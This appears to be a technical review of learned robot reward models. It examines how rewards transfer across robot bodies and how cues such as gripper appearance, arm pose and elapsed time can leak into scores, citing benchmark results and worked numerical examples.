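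RAPL's reward transferred fairly well from the Franka to the Kuka. Across 100 videos, its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.59 on the Franka and 0.47 on the Kuka. A baseline that learned to predict the reward directly from the same number of rankings had correlations of 0.38 and 0.31. The baseline was worse on both arms but not noticeably more tied to the Franka, since both methods lost about a fifth of their correlation when the robot changed.

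The gap is much larger in the trained policies. On the Kuka, RAPL's reward worked about as well as the true reward, while the baseline barely got above zero success. The baseline had also failed on the Franka, where it reached no more than about 10% success compared with about 70% for RAPL. Its reward was too poor to train even the robot it came from, so its failure on the Kuka need not be due to leakage.

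Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image contributed most to each method's embedding. The baseline's features responded strongly to the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's responded to the objects, the area of contact and the goal. Doubling the number of rankings made the baseline's features respond more to the objects and improved its policy, but the features still responded strongly to the robot's body. This fits the idea that the baseline was using the arm as a cue. But like a probe, these maps don't show how the reward would change if someone replaced the arm without moving the objects.

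Changing the body can improve the result. In X-MAGICAL, the sweeping benchmark, a reward learned from the short stick produced about 60% success when used to train the short stick to push two objects together. It produced about 80% with the medium stick, because a longer stick is better at keeping the objects together. RAPL's reward also transferred from the short stick to the gripper in a task that required avoiding a forbidden zone. Success on a new robot therefore depends on how well its body suits the task as well as on the reward, so a drop in success wouldn't by itself show leakage.

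Policies trained with a reward of XIRL's type had close to zero success in these transfer tests, but this is weak evidence against XIRL. The reward was learned from one source body instead of three, and it measures progress towards the goal, whereas these tasks also required the robot to reach the goal in a particular way. When the researchers removed that requirement in a test without a change of body, policies trained with XIRL's type of reward and with RAPL reached similar final success rates.

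These experiments used simulated preferences, and the policies received the true positions of the objects. An extended version of the work, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used rankings from real people to improve policies for three tasks on physical hardware. Its results on transfer between robots come from simulation.

### General reward models on a changed robot

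General reward models have usually seen many robots in training, which may make them depend less on any particular body. Lee and colleagues found that RoboReward's accuracy still varied across robot datasets. But the datasets also differ in their tasks, rooms and cameras, so the robot may not be the reason.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a better comparison because it repeats tasks on a second robot. It tested reward models on recordings of 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. In simulation, the standard robot was an ARX and the second was a pair of UR5e arms. In the real world, the standard robot was an AgiBot Genie02 and the second was a pair of ARX arms. A separate test kept the standard robot and changed the scene's appearance, lighting and clutter.

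One of their measures is success accuracy, the percentage of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task in which the success gets the higher final score. The table gives the average for some of the models, weighting simulation and the real world equally. Flora is a recent model for grading robot data, and GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are general-purpose models. ProcVLM and Robo-Dopamine are progress models that had access to one demonstration of each task on the standard robot.

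| Model | Standard robot | Changed robot | Changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 89.95 | 91.51 | 89.88 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 | 90.25 | 88.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.17 | 85.18 | 72.28 |
| Robometer-4B | 81.29 | 85.42 | 79.14 |
| RoboReward-4B | 28.10 | 25.03 | 29.69 |
| RoboReward-8B | 31.31 | 32.12 | 26.81 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 83.04 | 84.01 | 72.45 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B | 86.36 | 86.99 | 79.88 |

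Changing the robot did little harm to accuracy, which rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and test condition and fell by about 3 points at most. Changing the surroundings lowered accuracy in 20 of the 24, by as much as 12 points. An unfamiliar robot is unlikely to make success easier to recognise, so the successes and failures recorded on the second robot may simply have been easier to tell apart. That would hide some of the harm from the change of body.

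RoboReward scores attempts from 1 to 5, so a success and a failure can easily receive the same score, and the measure counts a tie as an error. Its low figures therefore don't mean that it usually prefers the failure. They also varied very little when the robot changed.

The change of robot had a clearer effect on tasks in which similar-looking scenes recur and the model has to remember what the robot has already done. For these tasks, the benchmark measures the rank correlation between the predicted score and elapsed time in successful attempts, multiplied by 100. Flora's result fell from 90.52 to 81.88, GPT-6.1 Sol's from 89.82 to 78.01 and Robometer's from 2.36 to −7.57. But the result for the smaller version of TOPReward, which uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete, rose from 39.06 to 81.14. The evidence that changing the robot generally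 lowers the correlation is therefore mixed, and a new robot may also change the pace and order of the movements.

The ProcVLM reward adjusts its weights using a demonstration from the standard robot. On the changed robot, it judged success about as accurately as before, but it was worse at matching attempts to the right instruction. The share of successful attempts for which the correct instruction scored higher than every instruction from another task fell from 59.73% to 48.46%.

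A more basic limit is that this comparison can miss the effect of a fixed cue, such as the gripper's appearance. Success accuracy compares attempts by the same robot, so it wouldn't change if an unfamiliar gripper lowered every score equally. The benchmark's other transfer measures use the order of scores within an attempt, or the changes between them, so they wouldn't change either. Liu and colleagues' results are good evidence that many reward models can still rank attempts on a different robot, but they don't show that a score of 0.8 means the same thing on both robots.

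A simple check, without swapping the robot while the objects stay in place, would be to compare the scores of successes on one robot with those of failures on the other. If some successes scored lower than failures, it would be unsafe to compare scores across robots, even if the ranking within each robot was perfect.

### Removing the robot's identity from the features

One remedy for a reward that responds to the robot's identity is to remove that identity from the features before computing the reward. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) did this in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, where the demonstrator and the learner appear from different viewpoints. They trained a second classifier to predict from the discriminator's features which of the two settings each image came from, and trained the feature network to make this classifier fail.

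The technique is called gradient reversal. Ordinary training calculates how each weight affects the error and moves it in the direction that makes the error smaller. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the identity classifier's signal before it reaches the feature network. If θ stands for that network's weights, each update is

θ ← θ − η(∂L_D/∂θ − λ ∂L_id/∂θ),

where L_D is the discriminator's loss, L_id is the identity classifier's loss, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reversal. The weights move towards features that help the discriminator and make identification harder.

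Żołna and colleagues found that this didn't adequately prevent their discriminator from using irrelevant features, probably because identity and expertise can coincide in imitation learning. If every dark gripper in the data belongs to the expert, features that hide the gripper's owner must also hide the difference between expert and beginner. Including failed attempts with the dark gripper would help separate identity from expertise. TRAIL instead applies its penalty only to images where the expert's skill isn't yet visible.

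Removing the robot's identity from a reward's features prevents the reward from using it, but doesn't guarantee that two robots in the same task state will get the same score. Suppose the task is finished in 80% of robot A's images and 20% of robot B's. A yes-or-no feature that reveals nothing about the robot must give "yes" equally often for both, say half the time. It must then give "no" for at least 30% of A's images even though the task is finished, and "yes" for at least 30% of B's even though it isn't. The same task state can therefore get different scores on different robots, which is leakage, even though nobody can identify the robot from the feature.

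Balancing the data removes this conflict, because a correct feature would then give "yes" equally often for both robots. But it doesn't solve the problem of a new body. Training against a classifier that has seen only light and dark grippers doesn't teach the feature network to ignore a red one, so the guarantee is weakest for the target robot.

*In-N-On* (2025) studied the features of a policy trained on human and robot data, rather than those of a reward. Before the researchers trained the features to hide the source, a probe could tell human data from robot data with 100% accuracy. This gives an idea of how much information there can be to remove, but a probe result doesn't show that the policy used the information. If the same probe's accuracy fell to chance after the training, that would show only that this probe could no longer find the difference.

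### What a fixed cue can do to training

TRAIL's baseline shows that a fixed cue can make the robot's reward nearly flat instead of only shifting every score by the same amount. When a discriminator relies on the gripper's colour, the policy has little to learn from, which is a signal-limited failure. The robot can't darken its gripper to earn more reward, so the policy can't exploit the colour alone.

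An offset in one robot's scores can cause errors when software compares scores across robots, as well as when it applies a fixed threshold. Suppose several robots share a reward model, and engineers keep the highest-scoring attempts as training data. If an unfamiliar gripper lowers one robot's scores by 0.4 points, that robot's successes may score 0.3 while another robot's failures score 0.35. The filter would then keep the failures over the successes, even though the reward ranks each robot's own attempts correctly.

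The effect of a fixed cue on the reward, such as the gripper's colour, can also depend on where the robot puts its arm. If the reward is lower whenever a light gripper is visible, the robot may earn more by moving the gripper behind an object or out of the picture.

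## Arm pose and movement towards the object

The arm's pose, unlike the gripper's colour, changes with almost every action the policy takes, so it is the cue the policy can control most directly. It also correlates closely with success in demonstrations. In every successful video of a person opening a drawer, the hand moves to the handle and finishes a little way out from the cabinet. A robot can move its gripper to the same spot without touching the drawer, leaving it shut.

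Some of the reward for arm pose comes from the training labels. Suppose a 60-frame video shows a hand reaching for a drawer until frame 24 and then pulling it open. A progress reward trained on elapsed time learns to give frame 24 a score of 0.4, although the drawer hasn't moved. If the model scores single images, it can fit that label only by responding to the hand, because nothing else in the image has changed.

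### How an arm can outweigh an object

The effect is easiest to calculate for a reward that compares images pixel by pixel. In this invented example, the arm covers 600 pixels and the object covers 40. Both stand out equally from the background, and every pixel that differs from the goal image adds 1 to the error. A misplaced arm adds error in two places: 600 pixels where it is and shouldn't be, and another 600 where it should be and isn't. A misplaced object adds 80 in the same way. (This assumes that the current and goal positions don't overlap.)

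| Final image | Error if the goal image shows the arm | Error if the goal image shows no arm |
|---|---|---|
| Object not moved, arm in some other pose | 1,280 | 680 |
| Object not moved, arm in the demonstrator's pose | 80 | 680 |
| Object not moved, arm out of view | 680 | 80 |
| Object moved to the goal, arm in some other pose | 1,200 | 600 |
| Object moved to the goal, arm in the demonstrator's pose | 0 | 600 |

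When the goal image shows the arm, matching the arm's pose removes 1,200 points of error and matching the object removes 80. A robot that copies the pose and ignores the object therefore removes 94% of the error. Matching both gives the lowest error, but a robot that does the task and finishes in a pose different from the one in the image scores far worse than one that only copies the pose.

Leaving the arm out of the goal image doesn't solve the problem. The arm then counts as an error wherever it appears, so the robot lowers the error most by withdrawing it. The error is 80 when the object is untouched and the arm is out of view, but 600 when the task is complete and the arm is still in view.

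### Separating the robot from the scene

In *Know Thyself*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this imbalance from robots that plan with images. A network predicts the images that would follow from many candidate sequences of actions. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, then plans again. No policy is trained on the cost, so the experiments show how a planner behaves when the cost responds to the robot instead of the task, which is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

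Such systems usually used the pixel error between the predicted image and the goal image as their cost function. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 report by Ebert and colleagues that the robot arm frequently dominated this cost. Planners often chose actions that moved the robot to its position in the goal image and ignored the objects. To make the cost usable, researchers normally had to photograph the robot in a plausible finishing pose, which tied the goal image to one robot.

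The proposed repair splits the cost into a robot term and a world term:

C = λ‖r − r_g‖ + ‖w − w_g‖.

Here r and r_g are the gripper's predicted and goal positions, and w and w_g are the predicted and goal images, which are compared only at pixels the robot doesn't cover. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the gripper's position matters. With λ = 0, the cost doesn't depend on the arm's pose, and the error in the invented example is 80 before the object moves and 0 afterwards, unless the arm hides part of the scene.

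Software can find the robot's pixels without machine learning. The robot's sensors measure its joint angles, and the manufacturer usually supplies a model of its shape. Once someone has calibrated the camera, software can project that shape into the image and mark every pixel it covers.

Hu and colleagues trained their prediction networks on videos of a small WidowX arm, then used them on two larger arms that were not in the training data, a simulated Fetch and a real Franka. They tested every combination of prediction network and cost. The robot-aware network masks out the robot and uses the robot's known motion to predict what happens to the rest of the scene. A push counted as a success if the object ended within 5 cm of its goal, and a pick-and-place attempt if it ended within 2.5 cm.

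| Prediction network | Cost | Fetch, push (simulated) | Fetch, pick and place (simulated) | Franka, push (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixel | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 |
| Robot-aware | Pixel | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/30 |
| Standard | Robot-aware | 12/20 | 4/20 | 6/30 |
| Robot-aware | Robot-aware | 18/20 | 8/20 | 22/30 |

With the robot-aware network and the pixel cost, none of the 70 attempts succeeded. Replacing only the pixel cost with the robot-aware cost brought 48 successes. A further test removed prediction errors by letting the planner use the simulator to look ahead. Over 100 pushes, with a stricter limit of 1 cm, the robot-aware cost succeeded 95% of the time and the pixel cost 16%.

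The goal images in these tests showed the object without any robot. The planners that used the pixel cost failed in the way the right-hand column of the invented example suggests. They tended to pull the arm back towards its base and leave the object where it was. The experiments show that an arm can affect an image comparison much more than the object does, but they don't show a robot copying a demonstrator's pose.

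The pixel cost did work on some arms. The standard planner succeeded in 86 of 100 simulated pushes on the original WidowX, and in 12 of 20 on the Fetch when a separate network first redrew it to look like a WidowX. How much the arm dominates the cost probably depends on its size and its contrast with the background, so a designer who checks the cost on one robot could easily miss the problem on the next.

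Masking also let the planner use goal images that showed a human arm instead of a robot arm. Hu and colleagues took five such images from videos of a person pushing objects and marked the arm manually. The planner reached all five goals with the robot-aware cost and none with the pixel cost.

For pick-and-place, the researchers kept the robot term and weighted it about equally with the world term. They gave the planner three goals in turn, for grasping, lifting and placing, and found that guidance about the gripper's position helped. With the robot term alone, however, the planner positioned the arm without regard to the block. This failure is expected, because the term contains no information about the block, but it shows that a planner can score well on pose without doing the task.

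Masking also has a loophole. The cost skips the robot's pixels, so a gripper held in front of a misplaced object hides part of the error. In the invented example, covering the object would cut the cost from 80 to 40. Hu and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in practice, because their planner was good enough to find the real solution, which has a lower cost. They also suggest adding a second camera, which raised pick-and-place success on the Fetch from 8 to 14 out of 20. Some of that gain may have come from a better view of the block's position.

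It's less clear how to mask out the robot for a reward like XIRL's, where an encoder turns the whole image into an embedding. Hu and colleagues expected masks to help learned costs too, but they tested only pixel comparisons, which can skip the robot's pixels. An encoder normally needs a complete rectangular image. Painting the robot black removes the arm's colour but leaves its silhouette, which still reveals the pose.

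### Arm and object in a learned embedding

A learned embedding needn't weight things by their area, so a small object can count for more than a large arm. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) measured the two separately in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. Their method, VIP, trains an encoder on about 72,000 short first-person clips of people doing everyday activities, with no robots in them. The training makes the distance between a frame's embedding and that of the clip's last frame reflect how many steps remain.

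The frozen encoder then scores a robot against a goal image g. With

S(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖,

where φ is the encoder and o is an image, the reward for moving from one image to the next is

R = S(o_(t+1)) − S(o_t).

The robot earns reward when its image moves closer to the goal and loses it when the image moves away.

The main simulated test used a Franka arm in a kitchen, with 12 tasks and three camera positions. The encoder had to transfer from people to a robot, but the goal image was the last frame of a demonstration by the same arm. The robot could therefore match the pose in the goal image exactly, which made copying the pose a possible shortcut. A planner tried candidate sequences of 12 actions in the simulator and used the reward to choose between them.

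After each step, Ma and colleagues measured how far the robot and the object were from their poses in the goal image. With VIP's reward, both errors fell fairly consistently across tasks and cameras. With rewards from several other encoders, which came from standard image-recognition training or earlier work on robot learning, the robot's pose error increased on average. Success rates with those encoders often fell when the planner had more candidates to choose from.

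The sequences that scored best under those encoders tended to move the arm away from the demonstrated pose, which is a different failure from the one in the pixel example. If the planners had copied the demonstrator's pose and ignored the object, the robot's error would have fallen while the object's stayed high. An average over many tasks could still hide some in which the arm matched the goal and the object didn't, but the result is no evidence that pose-matching was the usual failure of these rewards.

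VIP's success doesn't show that its reward ignores the arm. In the goal image, the arm and the object are both in their final positions, so a planner that moves both closer to those positions could be guided by a reward for the arm's position, the object's, or both. The experiment didn't include the image pairs needed to tell these apart, in which the arm is in its goal pose but the object hasn't moved, or the reverse.

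Ma and colleagues also compared VIP's reward with a handwritten reward for the kitchen tasks. For 8 of the 12 tasks, the two correlated highly from at least one camera, with R² as high as 0.95. This is good evidence that VIP measures something close to what the designers wanted, but the handwritten reward itself depends partly on the arm. It combines the object's error with the robot's pose error, a bonus for approaching the object and another for bringing the object close to its goal. A learned reward could therefore correlate well with it partly by tracking the arm.

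*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to goals described in words. In a video of a robot putting a hat on a bottle, the model's measure of distance to the goal rose for a while in the middle, as the robot lifted the hat higher than it needed to. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of inefficient action, but the hat and the gripper went up together, so the model might have been responding to either.

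### Credit for an unfinished attempt

The XIRL drawer example is simpler because the object doesn't move. When the arm hit the drawer without opening it, the environment's reward stayed at zero, but XIRL's reward gave partial credit. Zakka and colleagues interpret this as credit for correctly moving towards the drawer and present it as an advantage.

The drawer stayed shut throughout, so that credit counts as leakage. But Zakka and colleagues scored only one recorded attempt and trained no policy on the drawer task, so the example doesn't show whether a robot trained with this reward would eventually open the drawer or learn to keep bumping into it.

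Some reward models are trained on labels that give no credit for moving towards the object. Lee and colleagues' scoring rules for RoboReward give 1 out of 5 when the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, and 2 for a small but insufficient change. An arm resting beside a shut drawer should therefore get the lowest score. A progress model trained on elapsed time would have learned to give the same image 0.4 out of 1.

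Some of the shortened videos in RoboReward's training data presumably end with the arm close to an object it hasn't moved, and they teach the reward model that reaching an object doesn't complete the task. When Lee and colleagues left out the shortened videos but kept the other artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.075 points. The benchmark covers many kinds of mistake, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from misjudging arms that had only approached the object.

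However, cutting videos short can't produce the most dangerous example, in which the arm reaches its final pose but the object doesn't reach its final position. In a clip that stops early, the arm hasn't reached its final pose either. Real failures can include this case, as when a gripper closes on nothing and the arm finishes the movement anyway, but RoboReward had real failures from only one type of robot.

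According to Lee and colleagues, the reward model's mistakes cause part of the gap in success rate between policies trained with RoboReward and those trained with human rewards. The success rates alone don't show whether the arm's pose caused any of those mistakes.

### When credit for approaching is harmless

Designers have good reason to reward a robot for approaching an object, because it can't open a drawer without reaching it, and if it starts far away, random movements may never open the drawer. In the simulated kitchen, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to compare VIP's reward with a sparse one that gave credit only for success. Policies trained on VIP's reward reached about 40% success, while those trained on the sparse reward solved no tasks. Because VIP's reward also responds to the object, the comparison shows that frequent feedback helps, but not how much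 of the benefit came from rewarding the approach.

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called shaping. A particular form of it, potential-based shaping, gives credit for approaching without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as a higher number when the gripper is nearer the drawer. The robot then receives its ordinary task reward plus

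F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Added up over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

The potential of the starting state, Φ(s_0), doesn't depend on what the robot does. If the designer also sets the potential to zero when the episode ends, every policy gets the same total shaping reward, so the ranking of policies depends only on the task reward.

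An invented drawer task shows what happens when the designer doesn't follow this form. Opening the drawer earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 50 steps. The robot needs 10 steps to reach the handle and 10 more to open the drawer. γ is 1 to keep the sums simple.

| Behaviour | 0.1 for every step at the handle | 0.1 on arrival, deducted on leaving | The same, and also deducted at the end |
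|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait at the handle | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Open the drawer | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The bonus for every step at the handle also rewards the robot for taking longer, so it earns twice as much by waiting there as by opening the drawer. If the robot gets the bonus only for arriving, it gains nothing by staying. Deducting the bonus at the end also removes the small advantage of waiting there over doing nothing.

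Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the task reward, even if the potential Φ depends entirely on the arm's pose. The effect of Φ cancels out when policies are compared. But this guarantee requires a correct task reward, which a robot trained only on a learned reward doesn't have.

VIP's reward shows the difference. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues justify it by splitting it into two parts:

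R = (1 − γ)S(o_(t+1)) + [γS(o_(t+1)) − S(o_t)].

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, which a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues showed preserves the best policy for the rest of the reward. Here, the rest of the reward is the distance to the goal image in the embedding. If that distance changes with the arm's pose, shaping also preserves the resulting preference for certain poses.

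Without discounting, VIP's rewards for a whole episode add up to S at the last image minus S at the first. A policy therefore earns nothing extra for each step it hovers near the drawer, which is an improvement on rewarding every step at the handle. But the total still depends on the final image, which may score well if the gripper is in the demonstrator's place, even with the drawer shut.

A learned reward is more likely to score the arm's pose above success at the task when the robot's body differs from the demonstrators'. Suppose the robot has a longer arm and opens the drawer from an angle that no demonstrator used, so the image of its success scores 0.6. When it holds its gripper where the demonstrators' hands ended up, in front of a shut drawer, the image scores 0.7. The robot then gets a higher reward for the pose than for opening the drawer, and rewarding changes in the score instead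 of its level doesn't help. The same reward could have ranked success above the pose alone for the demonstrators, because their successes also ended in that pose.

XIRL also gives a reward at every step, but the reward is never positive, so the robot loses points while it waits beside the drawer. The robot scores better by opening the drawer, as long as an image of an open drawer earns a higher reward than an image of an arm beside a shut one. With this reward, too, the credit for approaching the object that Zakka and colleagues welcomed is safe only if success on the new body scores higher than the approach.

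Even when the policy with the highest reward does the task correctly, training may not find it. A robot that has learned to reach the handle but has never pulled the drawer open has no evidence that a higher reward is available. Planning has a similar limit. VIP's planner looked only 12 actions ahead and scored each sequence only by how close its last image was to the goal. If opening the drawer takes more than 12 actions, the highest-scoring plan may be to stop at the handle. The next plan can then start from there and include the pull. But if the robot first has to back away, for instance to turn its gripper, it can get stuck, because every plan that begins that way may end with a lower score than staying still.

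Before training, a designer can check how the reward scores a few photographs of the target robot. Some show the drawer open and the arm in poses this robot is likely to finish in. Others show the drawer shut and the gripper where the demonstrators' hands ended up. If any shut-drawer image scores higher than an open-drawer one, the robot can get a higher reward without doing the task.

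## Motion tempo and elapsed time

In X-MAGICAL, the gripper takes more than twice as long as the long stick to sweep up the debris. A reward that has learned the long stick's pace can give the gripper too much credit just because time has passed. A policy can only partly control the tempo cue, because time passes whether the robot hurries, slows down or stops.

### How a progress label turns into a clock

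The usual label t/T can approximate progress because successful demonstrators mostly keep moving towards the goal. A model can predict the label from the positions of the blocks, but also from anything else that changes steadily, including the number of frames it has seen.

A model that predicts task progress can sometimes get its training labels right from the frame number alone. Suppose it always receives eight frames spread evenly over a complete successful video. Their labels are always 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1, so a network that has each frame's place in the sequence can predict them perfectly without using the image content. When a robot uses this model during an attempt, the current image is always the last of the eight, so it always scores 1. Cutting the training videos at random points removes this shortcut, because the last frame can then have any label.

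A model that scores a video as it unfolds isn't given T, but it can learn how long the task usually takes, which depends on the body. The table shows Zakka and colleagues' average demonstration lengths for X-MAGICAL. The last column shows the label each body would have at time 48, in the same units, if it took exactly its average time.

| Body | Average length | Label at time 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 | 1.00 |
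| Medium stick | 59.9 | 0.80 |
| Short stick | 81.7 | 0.59 |
| Gripper | 110.8 | 0.43 |

A model that had learned only how the long stick's labels change with time would give the gripper a score of 1.00 at time 48, when the gripper's label is 0.43. Training on all three sticks would reduce this error but not remove it. If the model saw equal numbers of videos of each stick and used only the time, its best guess would be their average label at that time, 0.80.

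XIRL doesn't use these labels. Its encoder processes one image at a time, without a frame number, so the example illustrates a reward based on elapsed time, not XIRL's own reward. Demonstration length also varies a lot within each body, with a standard deviation of 28.5 for the long stick and 39.8 for the gripper. Elapsed time is therefore a poor guide to progress even on a familiar body, which encourages a model to use the blocks instead. A model is more likely to rely on elapsed time when all the demonstrations proceed at a steady pace.

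Bodies can differ in the steps they take as well as in their speed. Zakka and colleagues give the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person would probably scoop up all five together, while a two-fingered gripper might have to carry them one by one. Slowing down the person's video wouldn't make it match the gripper's, because the gripper goes back for another pen four times.

If all episodes have the same length, a clock in the reward, meaning a part that depends only on the step number, doesn't change which policy is best, so it gives the robot nothing to exploit. A success detector is more vulnerable. If it used only the long stick's clock and ended the episode at a score of 0.95, it would stop the gripper at time 46, about 40% of the way through a typical attempt, and report success even if the gripper had done nothing.

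### Which rewards depend on time

Some earlier methods compared each frame of the robot's attempt with the same-numbered frame of a reference video. If the reference video showed the long stick, a gripper moving at a normal pace for its body would seem far behind. Zakka and colleagues criticise matching frames by time because different bodies may need different speeds, and because some tasks have parts that can be done in any order.

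Later reward models use time in several other ways. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and classifies them by the question their output is used to answer. The table shows what would happen to the main kinds of reward if a robot did the same task at half speed.

| What the reward estimates | What it learns from time | Effect of half speed |
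|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference frame with the same number | Frame number | The robot falls steadily behind the reference |
| Fraction of the task completed | Fraction of the video elapsed | None if the model reads the scene, but too much credit if it reads a clock |
| Time left until completion | Seconds or steps | Twice as much time left in the same task state |
| Which of two frames is further along | Order | None on the training labels |
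| Quality of the whole attempt | Nothing directly | None, unless the video's length affects the grade |

RynnValue, a recent model that predicts the seconds left until completion, belongs in the third row. A slow robot has more time left than a fast one in the same task state, so predicting different times for them isn't a mistake. But if someone uses the prediction as a reward for the task state, that difference is leakage.

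XIRL's cycle-consistency loss uses frame numbers too, but only to check whether a round trip between two videos returns to the frame where it started, so frame 20 of the long stick's video can match frame 46 of the gripper's without penalty.

An embedding that recorded only absolute time would fail this check. If the long stick's video has 48 frames and the gripper's has 111, frame 100 of the gripper's video is closest in time to the long stick's last frame, which matches back to frame 48 of the gripper's video. That is 52 frames away from frame 100, so the squared-error loss is 2,704. Cycle-consistency therefore favours features that advance at each body's own pace, such as the number of blocks in the zone.

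Pauses are harder to handle. If a demonstrator stands still for 21 frames and the images are identical, the round trip can at best land in the middle of the pause, which gives an average loss of about 37. If the arm drifts a little during the pause, the encoder can lower the loss by tracking the drift, even though it is irrelevant to the task.

### Aligning failed attempts with successful ones

Cycle-consistency can handle different speeds but not failed attempts. Mattson and colleagues made the mixed-quality videos on which XIRL collapsed by adding increasing amounts of randomness to the actions of policies trained on the true reward. The videos showed 600 attempts per body, with the same number of attempts for each count of blocks pushed into the zone.

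The researchers learned the rewards from 200 attempts each by the short stick, the long stick and the gripper. They held out the medium stick and tested each reward on it by scoring 400 recorded attempts and by training new policies with five random seeds. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the learned and true rewards, each added up over a whole attempt. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards put the attempts in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

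| Reward | Rank correlation | Policy trained on the medium stick |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 0.78 | Consistently pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed-quality videos | 0.61 | Couldn't bring one block close to the zone |
| Goal classifier, mixed-quality videos | 0.61 | Did poorly |
| XIRL aligned within quality groups | 0.52 | Did much better than XIRL on mixed videos |
| Reward learned from preferences | 0.80 | Did slightly better than with quality groups |

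The version with quality groups sorted the attempts into 18 groups by their true reward and aligned videos only within a group.

In the failed attempt where XIRL's reward spiked at the end, most of the other rewards stayed low and nearly flat. Mattson and colleagues hypothesize that the spike occurs because alignment makes every ending look like a success. The better result with quality groups supports this, since grouping separates most failed endings from successful ones, but the groups also gave the method information about the true reward, which could also explain the improvement.

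The rank correlation may have missed the problem because it uses the sum over a whole attempt. A spike in the last 5 frames of a 100-frame recording may hardly change that sum. But a robot in training could go to the state that causes the spike and stay there. The training curves show only the true reward, so they don't reveal whether the robot did this or had no useful signal to follow.

To make the preference labels, the researchers simulated a person's choices by comparing average true reward per step. The long stick needs less time for the task, and total reward would have depended partly on how long each attempt lasted. But they mainly varied the quality of the attempts, so the collapse is evidence about alignment in time, not about differences in pace between bodies.

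### Do recent reward models follow the task or the clock?

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from attempts in which progress often doesn't track elapsed time. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies controlling five real robot bodies on 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot met each requirement of a task and when it undid its work. A program turned these marks into a task-state score that can fall as well as rise.

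The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that chooses between fixed answers. In every test, the evaluators scored recorded videos, so the results don't show what a robot would learn from these rewards. The tests also compared different outcomes of a task, not different bodies in the same task state.

One test checks whether the model's score moves in the same direction as the task state from one second to the next. The task state changed in 17,381 of these one-second steps and fell in only 1,702 of them. For rises and falls separately, the F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual cases it finds:

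F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A rule that always predicts a rise has an F1 of about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls. Its Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.474, which was better than 9 of the 18 specialised models tested with one camera. A high F1 on rises is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect when the robot loses progress.

Value-order correlation, a popular measure, is even easier to satisfy. It measures how well a model's scores correlate with elapsed time in successful videos, so a clock gets a perfect 1.000 without using any information from the scene. RoboReward scored 0.807 on this measure but had the lowest falling F1 of the specialised models, 0.072, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes.

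Each of the benchmark's four contrast suites separates the task state from a cue that normally accompanies it. The Action–Effect suite contains attempts in which the robot makes the right motion without achieving its effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper. In one video, the robot goes through the motion of watering a plant but doesn't water it, and six of the nine models whose scores the paper plots kept or raised their scores afterwards.

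In the Semantic/Ordered Constraint suite, the robot handles an object competently but breaks the instruction, for instance by putting the object in the wrong basket. Most of the models did worse on this suite than the rule that always predicts a rise. The general-purpose models detected dropped objects and failed releases fairly often, but after a wrong placement they predicted a fall hardly more often than they did overall. Robometer responded more clearly to wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half of these falls.

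Liang and colleagues also counted how many of the 34 failed attempts in these two suites had final scores that reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. This share is the model's false-credit rate. About half of the completed attempts reach the median by definition, so a model with a rate of 50% gives failures high scores about as often as successes. The rate was 3% for Flora, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer. It was 50% for VLAC-Cut, a model trained on videos with annotated failures and recoveries, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B, an earlier progress model.

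The Persistence/Reversal suite tests whether a model lowers its score when the robot loses something it had achieved. In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the shelf, which returns its progress to zero. Scores from five of the nine models fell to 0.05 or below, but two models ended with higher scores than before the accident. Across the benchmark, Robometer detected 55% of the drops in progress that followed the loss of an achievement, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. These percentages are rough because there were only 66 such drops, from seven attempts.

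The Visibility suite compares clear views of a task with views of the same attempt that hide part of the evidence. The poorer view lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 models compared. In 22 of the videos, no evidence of the task is visible at all. When seven general-purpose models compared a "before" image with an "after" image from these videos, they had to choose between progress and regress, with no option for uncertainty. Six of them chose progress in 55% to 99% of cases. When the models scored whole sequences, where they could leave scores unchanged, their scores stayed almost constant.

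Liang and colleagues conclude that dense rewards, which give a score throughout an attempt, follow the course of the attempt more closely than its task state. In one test, they used 27 evaluators to score 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the evaluators, the scores correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the task state in most of the attempts. For Robometer, they did so in 75% of the attempts.

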